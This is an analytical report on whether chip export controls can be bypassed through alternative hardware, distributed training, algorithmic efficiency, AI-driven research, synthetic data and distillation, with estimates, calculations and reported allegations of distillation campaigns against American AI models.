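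Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips imitate neurons that stay idle until they receive a signal, which saves energy when most of the network is idle. Intel's largest neuromorphic system, Hala Point, is a research machine with 1,152 chips. Intel makes those chips with EUV lithography, so they still depend on advanced manufacturing. In 2025 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented SpikingBrain, a family of language models inspired by such neurons, but trained them on several hundred conventional graphics processors from the Chinese company MetaX. No one has yet trained a leading language model on optical or neuromorphic hardware.

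### Training across distant sites

A developer can also use the usual chips but spread them across several sites. In ordinary training, every chip in a group works on a different batch of text, and the chips combine their results after each step. This requires very fast connections, which is why developers put so many chips in one place.

In the newer method, each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps several hundred steps and only then exchanges results with the others. Suppose all *K* sites start from the same weights, θ, and site *k* ends with weights θₖ. The coordinator averages the changes and updates the shared model:

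θ_new = θ + η × (1/*K*) × Σ(θₖ − θ).

The number η sets how far the shared model moves. If η is 1, the new model is the average of the copies. Every site then resumes training from the new weights. If the sites train for 500 steps between exchanges, they send results 500 times less often than if they exchanged them after every step. The copies may learn in different directions, making their average worse than a normally trained model. Developers limit this by exchanging results often enough and adding momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next.

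*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between the two kinds of training in its title. In distributed training, one company coordinates several of its own data centres. Google did this for Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, mainly because a single site could not easily supply enough power. In decentralised training, volunteers or separate companies contribute chips over the internet, ideally with nobody in central control.

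Decentralised training runs are growing but still far from the frontier. By mid-2025, start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion weights on chips on different continents, and these models did worse on benchmarks than others of their size. In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B described what they called the largest such run so far. It trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used above, the run took about 5 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the compute for LongCat 2.0.

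One obstacle to decentralised training is that each participant normally has to hold the entire model. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes dividing a model into blocks that different participants can train separately. Its best small model came close to one trained in the usual way, with a prediction error of 1.36 compared with about 1.32, but it was trained on a single machine. In simulations of slow networks, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time. A run over the public internet did learn, but its error was still 1.81 at the end. Toth and Oprisa work for a start-up that wants to sell the method, and their experiments are many orders of magnitude smaller than a leading training run.

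None of these methods reduces the amount of arithmetic in a training run. Kryś and colleagues stress this point about training with less communication, and they expect export controls on chips to stay relevant. Large companies can adopt any improvement too, and apply it to many more chips. For a country under export controls, the main benefit is that it could combine the chips in several data centres that are each too small for a big run, though it would not gain any chips. Regulators who rely on finding one very large building would have a harder task, because a training run might no longer need one.

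### What each alternative still needs

The table compares the alternatives by the inputs they avoid and the inputs they still require.

| Alternative | State in late 2026 | What it avoids | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's and Amazon's chips | Train leading models | Nvidia's processors | Leading foundry, EUV, high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging |
| Memory on the processor | In commercial use, mainly for inference | High-bandwidth memory; in Groq's first chip, also EUV | A foundry and much more silicon per model |
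| Huawei's Ascend chips | Train large models; supply is short | Nvidia's processors; EUV when SMIC makes the dies | DUV machines and spare parts, high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging |
| Chinese EUV machine | Prototype; no working chips reported by late 2025 | ASML's EUV machines | Precision mirrors, a reliable light source, the rest of a chip factory |
| X-ray lithography | Test patterns from a start-up | ASML's machines | Compact accelerators, masks, the rest of a chip factory |
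| Nanoimprint | Early machines, best suited to memory | EUV light sources and mirrors | Near-perfect templates, the rest of a chip factory |
| Optical processors | Small demonstrations | Some electronic arithmetic | Electronic chips for memory and conversion |
| Brain-inspired chips | Research systems | Nvidia's processors | A foundry, often an advanced one, and training methods that work at scale |
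| Training across distant sites | In use within large companies; small runs over the internet | One very large site and its power supply | As many AI chips as before, with their memory |

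## More efficient algorithms and different kinds of AI

Better algorithms, unlike the hardware alternatives above, reduce the arithmetic needed for a training run. If a developer learns to reach a capability with a tenth of the compute, it can still do so under a control that leaves it a tenth of the chips. Harithas, the CSIS analyst, thought such a breakthrough was the most likely way for China to make hardware less important. Whether he is right depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and on whether it would keep improving for a developer whose chip supply had stopped growing.

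### How fast efficiency improves

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to pick a benchmark score, list the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and draw a line through the points. Researchers can also fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and release date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a guide by Anson Ho, explains why both methods give unreliable results. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy for new models within a few years, so few data points are usable.

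The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, which studied more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute required for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly 3× a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach of MIT and colleagues, found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Gundlach's team then looked only at open models, to exclude the effects of competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left about 3× a year for algorithms, the same figure as Ho's.

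Newer estimates are mostly higher. In 2025, Ho and different colleagues estimated 6× a year with their main method, and 10× and 20× with two others. The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he drew trend lines through models released between 2023 and 2025. The median line fell by 16× a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement fell by about 60×.

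Part of the gap arises because the 2024 estimate of 3× covers only pretraining, while Scher also counted the later stages, in which developers have made large gains by training models to reason at length before they answer. His estimate is also of how quickly other developers catch up with a capability that someone has already demonstrated. They can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's outputs, so catching up can be much faster than progress at the frontier.

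The rest of the gap is noise. Scher's estimates for individual capability levels range from 2× to about 30,000× a year, and some are based on only two or three models. A critic commenting on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. The critic still agreed that 3× is too low for catching up. Scher forecasts 20× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×, and Ho's best guess is 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

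At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only 1.6× a year when training data and model size stay the same.

### What this does to a fixed limit

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. The largest training runs have probably passed that level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, the time until it is 100 times smaller, at 10²⁴, is

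years = log(100) / log(*g*).

| Fall in required compute per year | Basis | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach, with fixed data and model size | 9.8 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 4.2 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate | 2.6 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 2.0 |
| 16× | Scher's median | 1.7 |
| 60× | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 |

At the efficiency of DeepSeek's V3 run, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 34,000 H800 chips for 100 days. A run of 10²⁴ would need about 340, few enough to fit in an ordinary server room. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, a single chip could match the 10²⁶ run in 100 days after about nine and a half years. That would take about four and a half years at 10× a year and two and a half at 60×. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain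 AI, thinks that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics processor were enough.

These dates are based on the assumption that efficiency improves at a constant rate, however small the training run becomes. Ho doubts that the past rate reflects a steady stream of inventions. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so progress of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two models' algorithms are not very different. He thinks that much of the improvement came from better training data, and that some of it appeared only because developers were using more compute.

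### Why the leader gains too

Even if the fast estimates are right, developers with plenty of chips can also use more efficient algorithms. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The paper cites an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which helps all developers, including the one with the largest budget.

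Suppose a leader can use 10²⁶ operations for a training run and a denied developer can use 10²⁴. Neither adds any chips, and efficiency improves tenfold a year for both. After two years, the denied developer can train the model that the leader can train today. The leader can train a model that would take 10²⁸ operations with today's methods, so it still has a hundredfold advantage. A control meant to keep a fixed capability from the denied developer therefore stops working after two years, but a control meant to preserve the leader's advantage is as effective as it was at the start.

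The leader's advantage shrinks when performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute now helps little there. If some dangerous capability works the same way, so that a model either can design a weapon or can't, a leader gains little by far exceeding the requirement. Leading companies widen their lead by keeping some new methods to themselves, whereas Pilz and colleagues assume at first that everyone gets new methods at the same time.

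Data on real models fit this account fairly well. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to attribute differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, progress shared by the whole field, each company's skill, and factors specific to each model. Compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the best models' performance. The training compute of the best models grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress in algorithms was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

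Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold in about two years. Some companies used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than small developers did. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 fits this pattern.

The 5,000-fold figure is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the period, so outsiders have to estimate its training compute. The data also stop just as reasoning models were spreading. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the following year without much growth in training compute, so training compute alone does not explain the improvement.

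### Gains that appear only at large scale

The threshold calculation assumes that a more efficient algorithm reduces the compute every developer needs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with one modern component removed at a time, such as the method for adjusting the weights or for marking the order of the words, and measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7×, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9× more efficient than the old baseline because the improvements overlapped.

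That is far less than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. To look for the rest of the gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes with two designs. The older one, the LSTM, processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use, compares all the words in a passage with one another. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8× at a fairly high error to 29× at a lower error that took more compute to reach.

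A short derivation shows why that happens. Suppose that the part of a model's error that training can remove falls as *C*^(−*a*) with the old design and as *C*^(−*b*) with the new one, where *C* is compute and *b* is larger than *a*. To match a new model trained with compute *C*, the old design needs *C*^(*b*/*a*), so the saving is

*C*^(*b*/*a*) / *C* = *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1),

leaving out constant factors. If *b* is 25% larger than *a*, every 10,000-fold increase in compute makes the saving ten times larger. A developer who stays small never gets most of it.

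Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of 2023, about 10²² operations in their series, and could account for a total gain of 3,360× from better algorithms. The switch to the Transformer contributed 352×. Developers gained another 3.7× by changing how they divided compute between model size and data. They had followed a 2020 recipe that favoured very large models until DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that size and data should grow together. These two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both yield larger gains when more compute is used. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be as low as 20×, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

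According to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, a cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than the usual estimate of 3× a year suggests if most gains need large runs. Governments would then have less need to restrict research as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, so capability levels off if compute stops growing. But it also points out that researchers with a fixed supply of compute might instead look for methods that suit small runs, which few people at the frontier have reason to do today.

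This evidence is only suggestive. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, while LongCat 2.0 has about 55,000 times as many, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude in compute. The tests also leave out improvements in data and in the later stages of training. The result matters less for China than it first appears, because Chinese developers already use Transformers and train with about 10²⁵ operations, well inside the range where the known large-scale gains apply. The finding is more reassuring about small groups with a few hundred chips, and about further falls in the compute requirement, towards 10²⁴ operations and below.

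### How much compute it takes to find new methods

Chip controls could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it estimates how much compute the experiments in the original paper took.

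Many of the 36 innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could repeat them in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

Barnett found that capping each project at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations he studied. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which have enough chips for this kind of research.

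Ho's figures count only published experiments. They omit failed attempts and most of the later work showing that a method still helped in much larger models. That later work can be decisive. Ho cites an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 and found that many ideas that looked good at small scale disappointed at large scale. The compute behind a typical innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median project in 2028 will use 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. A Chinese laboratory could still run a project of that size, though not many times over.

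Barnett gives each innovation equal weight, whereas Gundlach and colleagues find that the Transformer matters far more than the others. Their result suggests that a chip control limits how much a developer gains from a discovery, wherever it was made. It does not support the idea that a control prevents discovery, because the Transformer took little compute to discover.

### Can researchers replace compute?

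A country with few chips and many good engineers might make up for the shortage by thinking harder and running fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far that is possible. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ, which appeared above in the discussion of wartime shortages. Here the two inputs are research compute, *K*, and researchers, *H*. If a company keeps its costs as low as it can, then

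ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant,

where *w* is the wage and *r* the price of compute. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company for which the two are good substitutes buys far more chips per researcher. Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and estimated σ at 2.58, which means that researchers can replace compute fairly easily.

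They then assumed instead that researchers need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the leading models, rather than a certain number of operations. Each such experiment costs more as those models grow. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

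The two results conflict because the price of an operation fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In both cases, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. That growing share suggests that companies readily substituted compute for labor if compute was getting cheaper, but that they could not do without experiments if experiments were getting more expensive.

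The difference greatly changes how much a chip control would reduce research. Suppose compute makes up half the cost of research and a control removes 90% of the compute. By the formula used earlier for denied inputs, research output would fall to 46% of its original level if σ is 2.58 and to 10% if σ is zero. A developer that gives up matching the leader's scale would keep more than that 10%, because it could run its experiments at the size of its own smaller models.

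The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, and they acknowledge it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

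### Research by AI systems

Both versions assume that researchers are people, but AI systems now do part of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents failed three quarters of the tasks that involved writing complex code for running models.

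METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, found a similar pattern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

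The effect on the pace of progress already seems large. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study METR conducted inside Anthropic, which estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

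If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress everywhere, every period in the table above would be half as long. But AI researchers run on chips. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest use. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour per chip, $2,400 would rent 40 chips for a full day, though list prices also include profit. Whitfill and Wu's model likewise counts a company's researchers as its human researchers plus the number of AI researchers its inference compute can support. A developer under a chip control therefore loses both experiments and AI researchers, so AI researchers can no longer make up for the lost experiments.

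This favours the leader as long as it keeps its models and methods to itself. But Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. A country denied new chips could steal such a model and run it on the chips it already has to find more efficient algorithms. It is unclear how much the country would gain from running thousands of copies, because research is hard to split into parts that can be done in parallel. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that this limit could hold back progress even after AI does all the research.

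### Sutton's argument

All these estimates concern language models and their close relatives. A critic of chip controls could argue that another kind of AI might need far less compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reports that a growing number of researchers regard language models as a dead end. Even if they are right, this would help a developer denied chips only if the alternative needed fewer of them.

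Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, gave a reason to doubt that it would. In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. Chess programs that searched enormous numbers of moves overtook programs built on expert players' understanding, and the same thing happened later in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but it eventually hindered methods that improved with scale.

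The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that the successful methods also contain much human design. For example, engineers built image-recognition networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture, so the networks did not have to learn this. Brooks also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, added that built-in knowledge matters most where data are scarce. The Transformer supports both sides, because people designed it, and measurements by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it succeeded by making better use of large amounts of compute.

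Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling cost of computation, which means that a researcher who assumes a fixed amount soon loses to one who waits for more. Under strict chip controls, however, a developer does face a roughly fixed amount. A method that needs little computation but scales badly may then be the best choice available, even though it would lose to other methods if chips were freely available. Sutton's history is therefore weak evidence about whether such methods can reach a given level of capability, but it does suggest that they won't keep up with a rival who has many more chips.

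In a 2025 interview, Sutton said that language models depend too much on human text and that systems which learn from their own experience will overtake them. Such systems need an enormous number of trials, which takes a lot of compute.

### World models

A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. A system can use it to try out plans before acting. Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build such systems. Google DeepMind and World Labs, a start-up founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, are working on models that generate three-dimensional scenes.

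Some evidence suggests that world models save compute on particular tasks. DeepMind's Dreamer, described in Nature in 2025, learned to find diamonds in a slightly simplified version of the video game Minecraft. It practised mostly in situations it predicted itself, not in the game, and used one graphics processor for nine days. An earlier OpenAI system used 720 older processors for nine days and also learned from recordings of human players. LeCun's former group at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings. The model predicts a compressed description of what will happen instead of generating each image, so it could plan a robot's next movement in 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a model that generates video.

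Neither system can write software or answer scientific questions. Nobody has shown that a world model could reach the general abilities of a leading language model with less compute. DeepMind has not published how much compute it used to train Genie 3, its scene generator, but video models usually need a lot.

### Hybrids with symbolic reasoning

Symbolic programs work with explicit rules, such as the axioms of geometry, and people can inspect every step. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks will need to be combined with such programs. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, is the clearest case of such a hybrid saving compute. Its symbolic part deduced everything that followed from a diagram, and when that didn't produce a proof, a small language model added a new point or line. The symbolic part alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems, and the combination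 solved 25. The language model had only 151 million weights, about a ten-thousandth of LongCat's total.

The saving depended on geometry having a compact set of rules. AlphaProof, a more general DeepMind system that checks its proofs with a symbolic program, needed up to three days for some of the problems it solved at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, language models from DeepMind and OpenAI did better, writing their proofs in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit. A developer denied advanced chips could still use hybrids to get strong tools in narrow fields with clear rules, which may include some dangerous fields. For broader tasks, the symbolic program now mostly serves as a checker for a large language model, which still needs those chips.

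### Brain emulation

Researchers have made progress in mapping brains. In 2024 a consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A simple simulation based on the map correctly predicted which neurons control feeding and grooming. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and no one has mapped even a whole mouse brain in comparable detail.

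Emulation also seems to need the most compute of these approaches. In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners simulated a mouse's cortex, with about nine million neurons, on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The simulation ran about thirty times slower than a real brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the electrical signals between neurons in a human brain would take around 10¹⁸ operations per second, and a more detailed simulation 10²². An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so one emulation at normal speed would need at least 1,000 chips, or ten million if the extra detail is necessary. This route would therefore also be closed to a country without advanced chips.

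### Brain-like learning

Copying how brains learn, without copying a particular brain, is a more promising way to save compute. People learn a language from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model is trained on, and the brain runs on about 20 watts.

A rough calculation shows how much room there might be. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain, given the right software. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's learning up to that age would correspond to

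10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

That is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in the example above. A thousand H100s at full speed could do it in 12 days. The estimate could be off by a factor of about a hundred in either direction, and it leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual started learning. Still, it is the best reason to think that human-level learning with far fewer chips is physically possible.

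Nobody knows what software is best for building advanced AI. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of the American company Numenta, builds systems modelled on the repeated columns of the brain's cortex. In 2025 it reported that one of them had learned a very small task, recognising 77 household objects, with far less computation than a standard image model. The same year, Sapient, a Singapore start-up, presented a "hierarchical" reasoning model inspired by the brain. With only 27 million weights, it solved about 40% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a well-known test of abstract reasoning, beating some large language models. The test's organisers then found that the brain-like hierarchy contributed little and that most of the gain came from letting the model revise its answer repeatedly. A researcher at Samsung simplified the design, cut it to 7 million weights and scored 45%. These tiny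 models can solve only the kinds of puzzle they are trained on.

If someone found a general method that learned with as little computation as a person, chip controls could not keep human-level AI from a country with even a few thousand good chips. Barnett calls such a shift speculative but says it could make limits on training compute obsolete. The leader might still keep its advantage, because a company with a hundred times as many chips could train a hundred such systems at once, or try to make one that learns more than any person can.

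## Synthetic data and learning from stronger models

Data is the remaining part of a route. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, and that developers would use them up between 2026 and 2032. Developers now also train on text that models write, on tasks that a computer can mark, and on the answers of stronger models. A developer short of chips could use any of these, but they save very different amounts of compute.

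### Text written by models

Most synthetic text for pretraining is human text that a model has reworded. The model might turn a web page into a textbook passage or a list of questions and answers, so that another model can be trained on the same facts in several forms. In a 2025 test by Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, a model trained ten times on the same encyclopaedia text correctly answered 23.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 28.9% for a model trained once on each of ten different rewordings.

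Generating synthetic text takes less compute than training on it. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, and training on one takes six. If a model as large as the student generates all of the student's training text, and the student trains on it once, total compute rises by about a third. A smaller model can reword existing text with less compute.

Better text can also shorten training. DatologyAI, an American company that sells data preparation, reported in 2025 that a model with 8 billion weights learned up to 7.7 times faster from the company's reworded text than from ordinary web text, and 2.7 times faster than from a synthetic collection made by Nvidia. The second comparison is fairer, because serious developers already filter and rewrite their data. A gain of that size resembles one from a better algorithm and is also available to the leading developer.

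Models can't learn indefinitely from one another's text alone. In a 2024 study in Nature, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and the later ones lost rare information and began producing nonsense. Other researchers found that developers can avoid this by adding synthetic text to human text instead of replacing the human text. Alibaba did so on a large scale in 2025, when it trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, including trillions generated by earlier Qwen models. But a developer with few chips usually runs out of compute before it runs out of text. LongCat 2.0's training text amounted to only about an eighth of Epoch's estimate of the supply of human text.

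### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

A developer can also give a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests. The model makes many attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the reasoning behind the successful ones more likely. This method doesn't require a stronger model, so it is the most independent of these sources.

The best-known experiment is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, described in Nature in 2025. Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, less than 4% of the chip time DeepSeek had spent training the underlying model, V3. Developers then scaled the method up quickly. In July 2025 xAI said it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining. The rapid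 progress that METR measured in 2026 was mostly on tasks suited to this kind of training.

When a model learns by attempting problems, most of the computing goes into generating the attempts. This is inference, which Chinese chips already do well. But the model learns little until it succeeds. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average for one success, which is ten attempts at *p* = 0.1 and 100,000 at *p* = 0.00001.

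A weak model therefore can't cheaply learn to solve problems far beyond its ability through practice. In 2025, researchers led from Tsinghua University found that, given enough attempts, models could solve at least as many problems before reinforcement learning as after it. This suggests that practice mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. But Nvidia researchers reported that longer training produced new abilities on some tasks, so the question remains open. Either way, starting with a better model helps a great deal, and the cheapest way to get one is to have it learn from someone else's stronger model.

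### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A paying customer usually gets only the generated text, which contains less information.

In 2025, Alibaba compared two ways of improving a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 chip-hours. Having a larger Qwen model correct the smaller model's own attempts, token by token, raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 chip-hours. The second method used about a tenth of the compute, but it depended on a larger model that Alibaba had already trained.

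A follower that relies on distillation doesn't have an independent route to advanced AI. The teacher model was trained on the leader's chips and runs on them, so a follower that buys its answers is indirectly using those chips. The follower can't continue distilling if the leader withdraws access, and it soon has nothing new to copy if the leader stops improving.

The follower also lags the leader by at least the time the leader keeps a new model to itself, plus the time it takes to collect the model's answers and train on them. If the leader kept a model to itself for two months, and the follower then spent one month collecting answers and two months training, the follower would be at least five months behind. Collection can start very soon after release. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude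 model within 24 hours of the model's release.

### Can the student pass the teacher?

Imitation alone gives no reason to expect a student model to surpass its teacher, but developers seldom stop at imitation. Microsoft's phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights released in December 2024, was trained largely on synthetic text, much of it written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It surpassed GPT-4o on reasoning tests, scoring 56.1% against 50.6% on graduate-level science questions and also doing better in mathematics. But it did much worse on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, scoring 3.0% against 39.4%.

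One way to do this is to discard the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem 30% of the time, and the developer generates eight attempts at each problem and uses a checking program to keep only the correct ones. The chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. A student that learned to produce those answers would be much more reliable than the teacher on a single try. The checking program supplies the extra information, so the method works best where such programs exist. A developer can also combine teachers that are good at different things, or follow distillation with practice. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first imitated human players and then improved by playing against itself until it beat one of the world's best in 2016.

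Follow-up training can therefore make a follower's model better than the particular model it learned from. Overtaking the leader is harder, because the leader can give its own model the same training with more chips. The follower's best hope is that the gains from this training level off. Researchers at Meta, who used more than 400,000 chip-hours on experiments in 2025, found that performance rose along an S-shaped curve and then flattened. Near the top of such a curve, the leader's extra compute adds little, and a follower with an equally good starting model could catch up. To improve further, both would need a better starting model, which requires large-scale pretraining.

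### What American companies and agencies allege

Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a further accusation in June. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

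OpenAI has made similar charges. In a February memo to a US House committee, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began in early July. The campaign used more than 15,000 accounts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). OpenAI linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence.

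The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further that month in a joint advisory, which accuses six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens and calls distillation the core of their strategy. Not all of its details are reliable. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. The six developers don't include Meituan or ByteDance, so the advisory gives no reason to attribute LongCat's results to distillation, although it doesn't rule that out.

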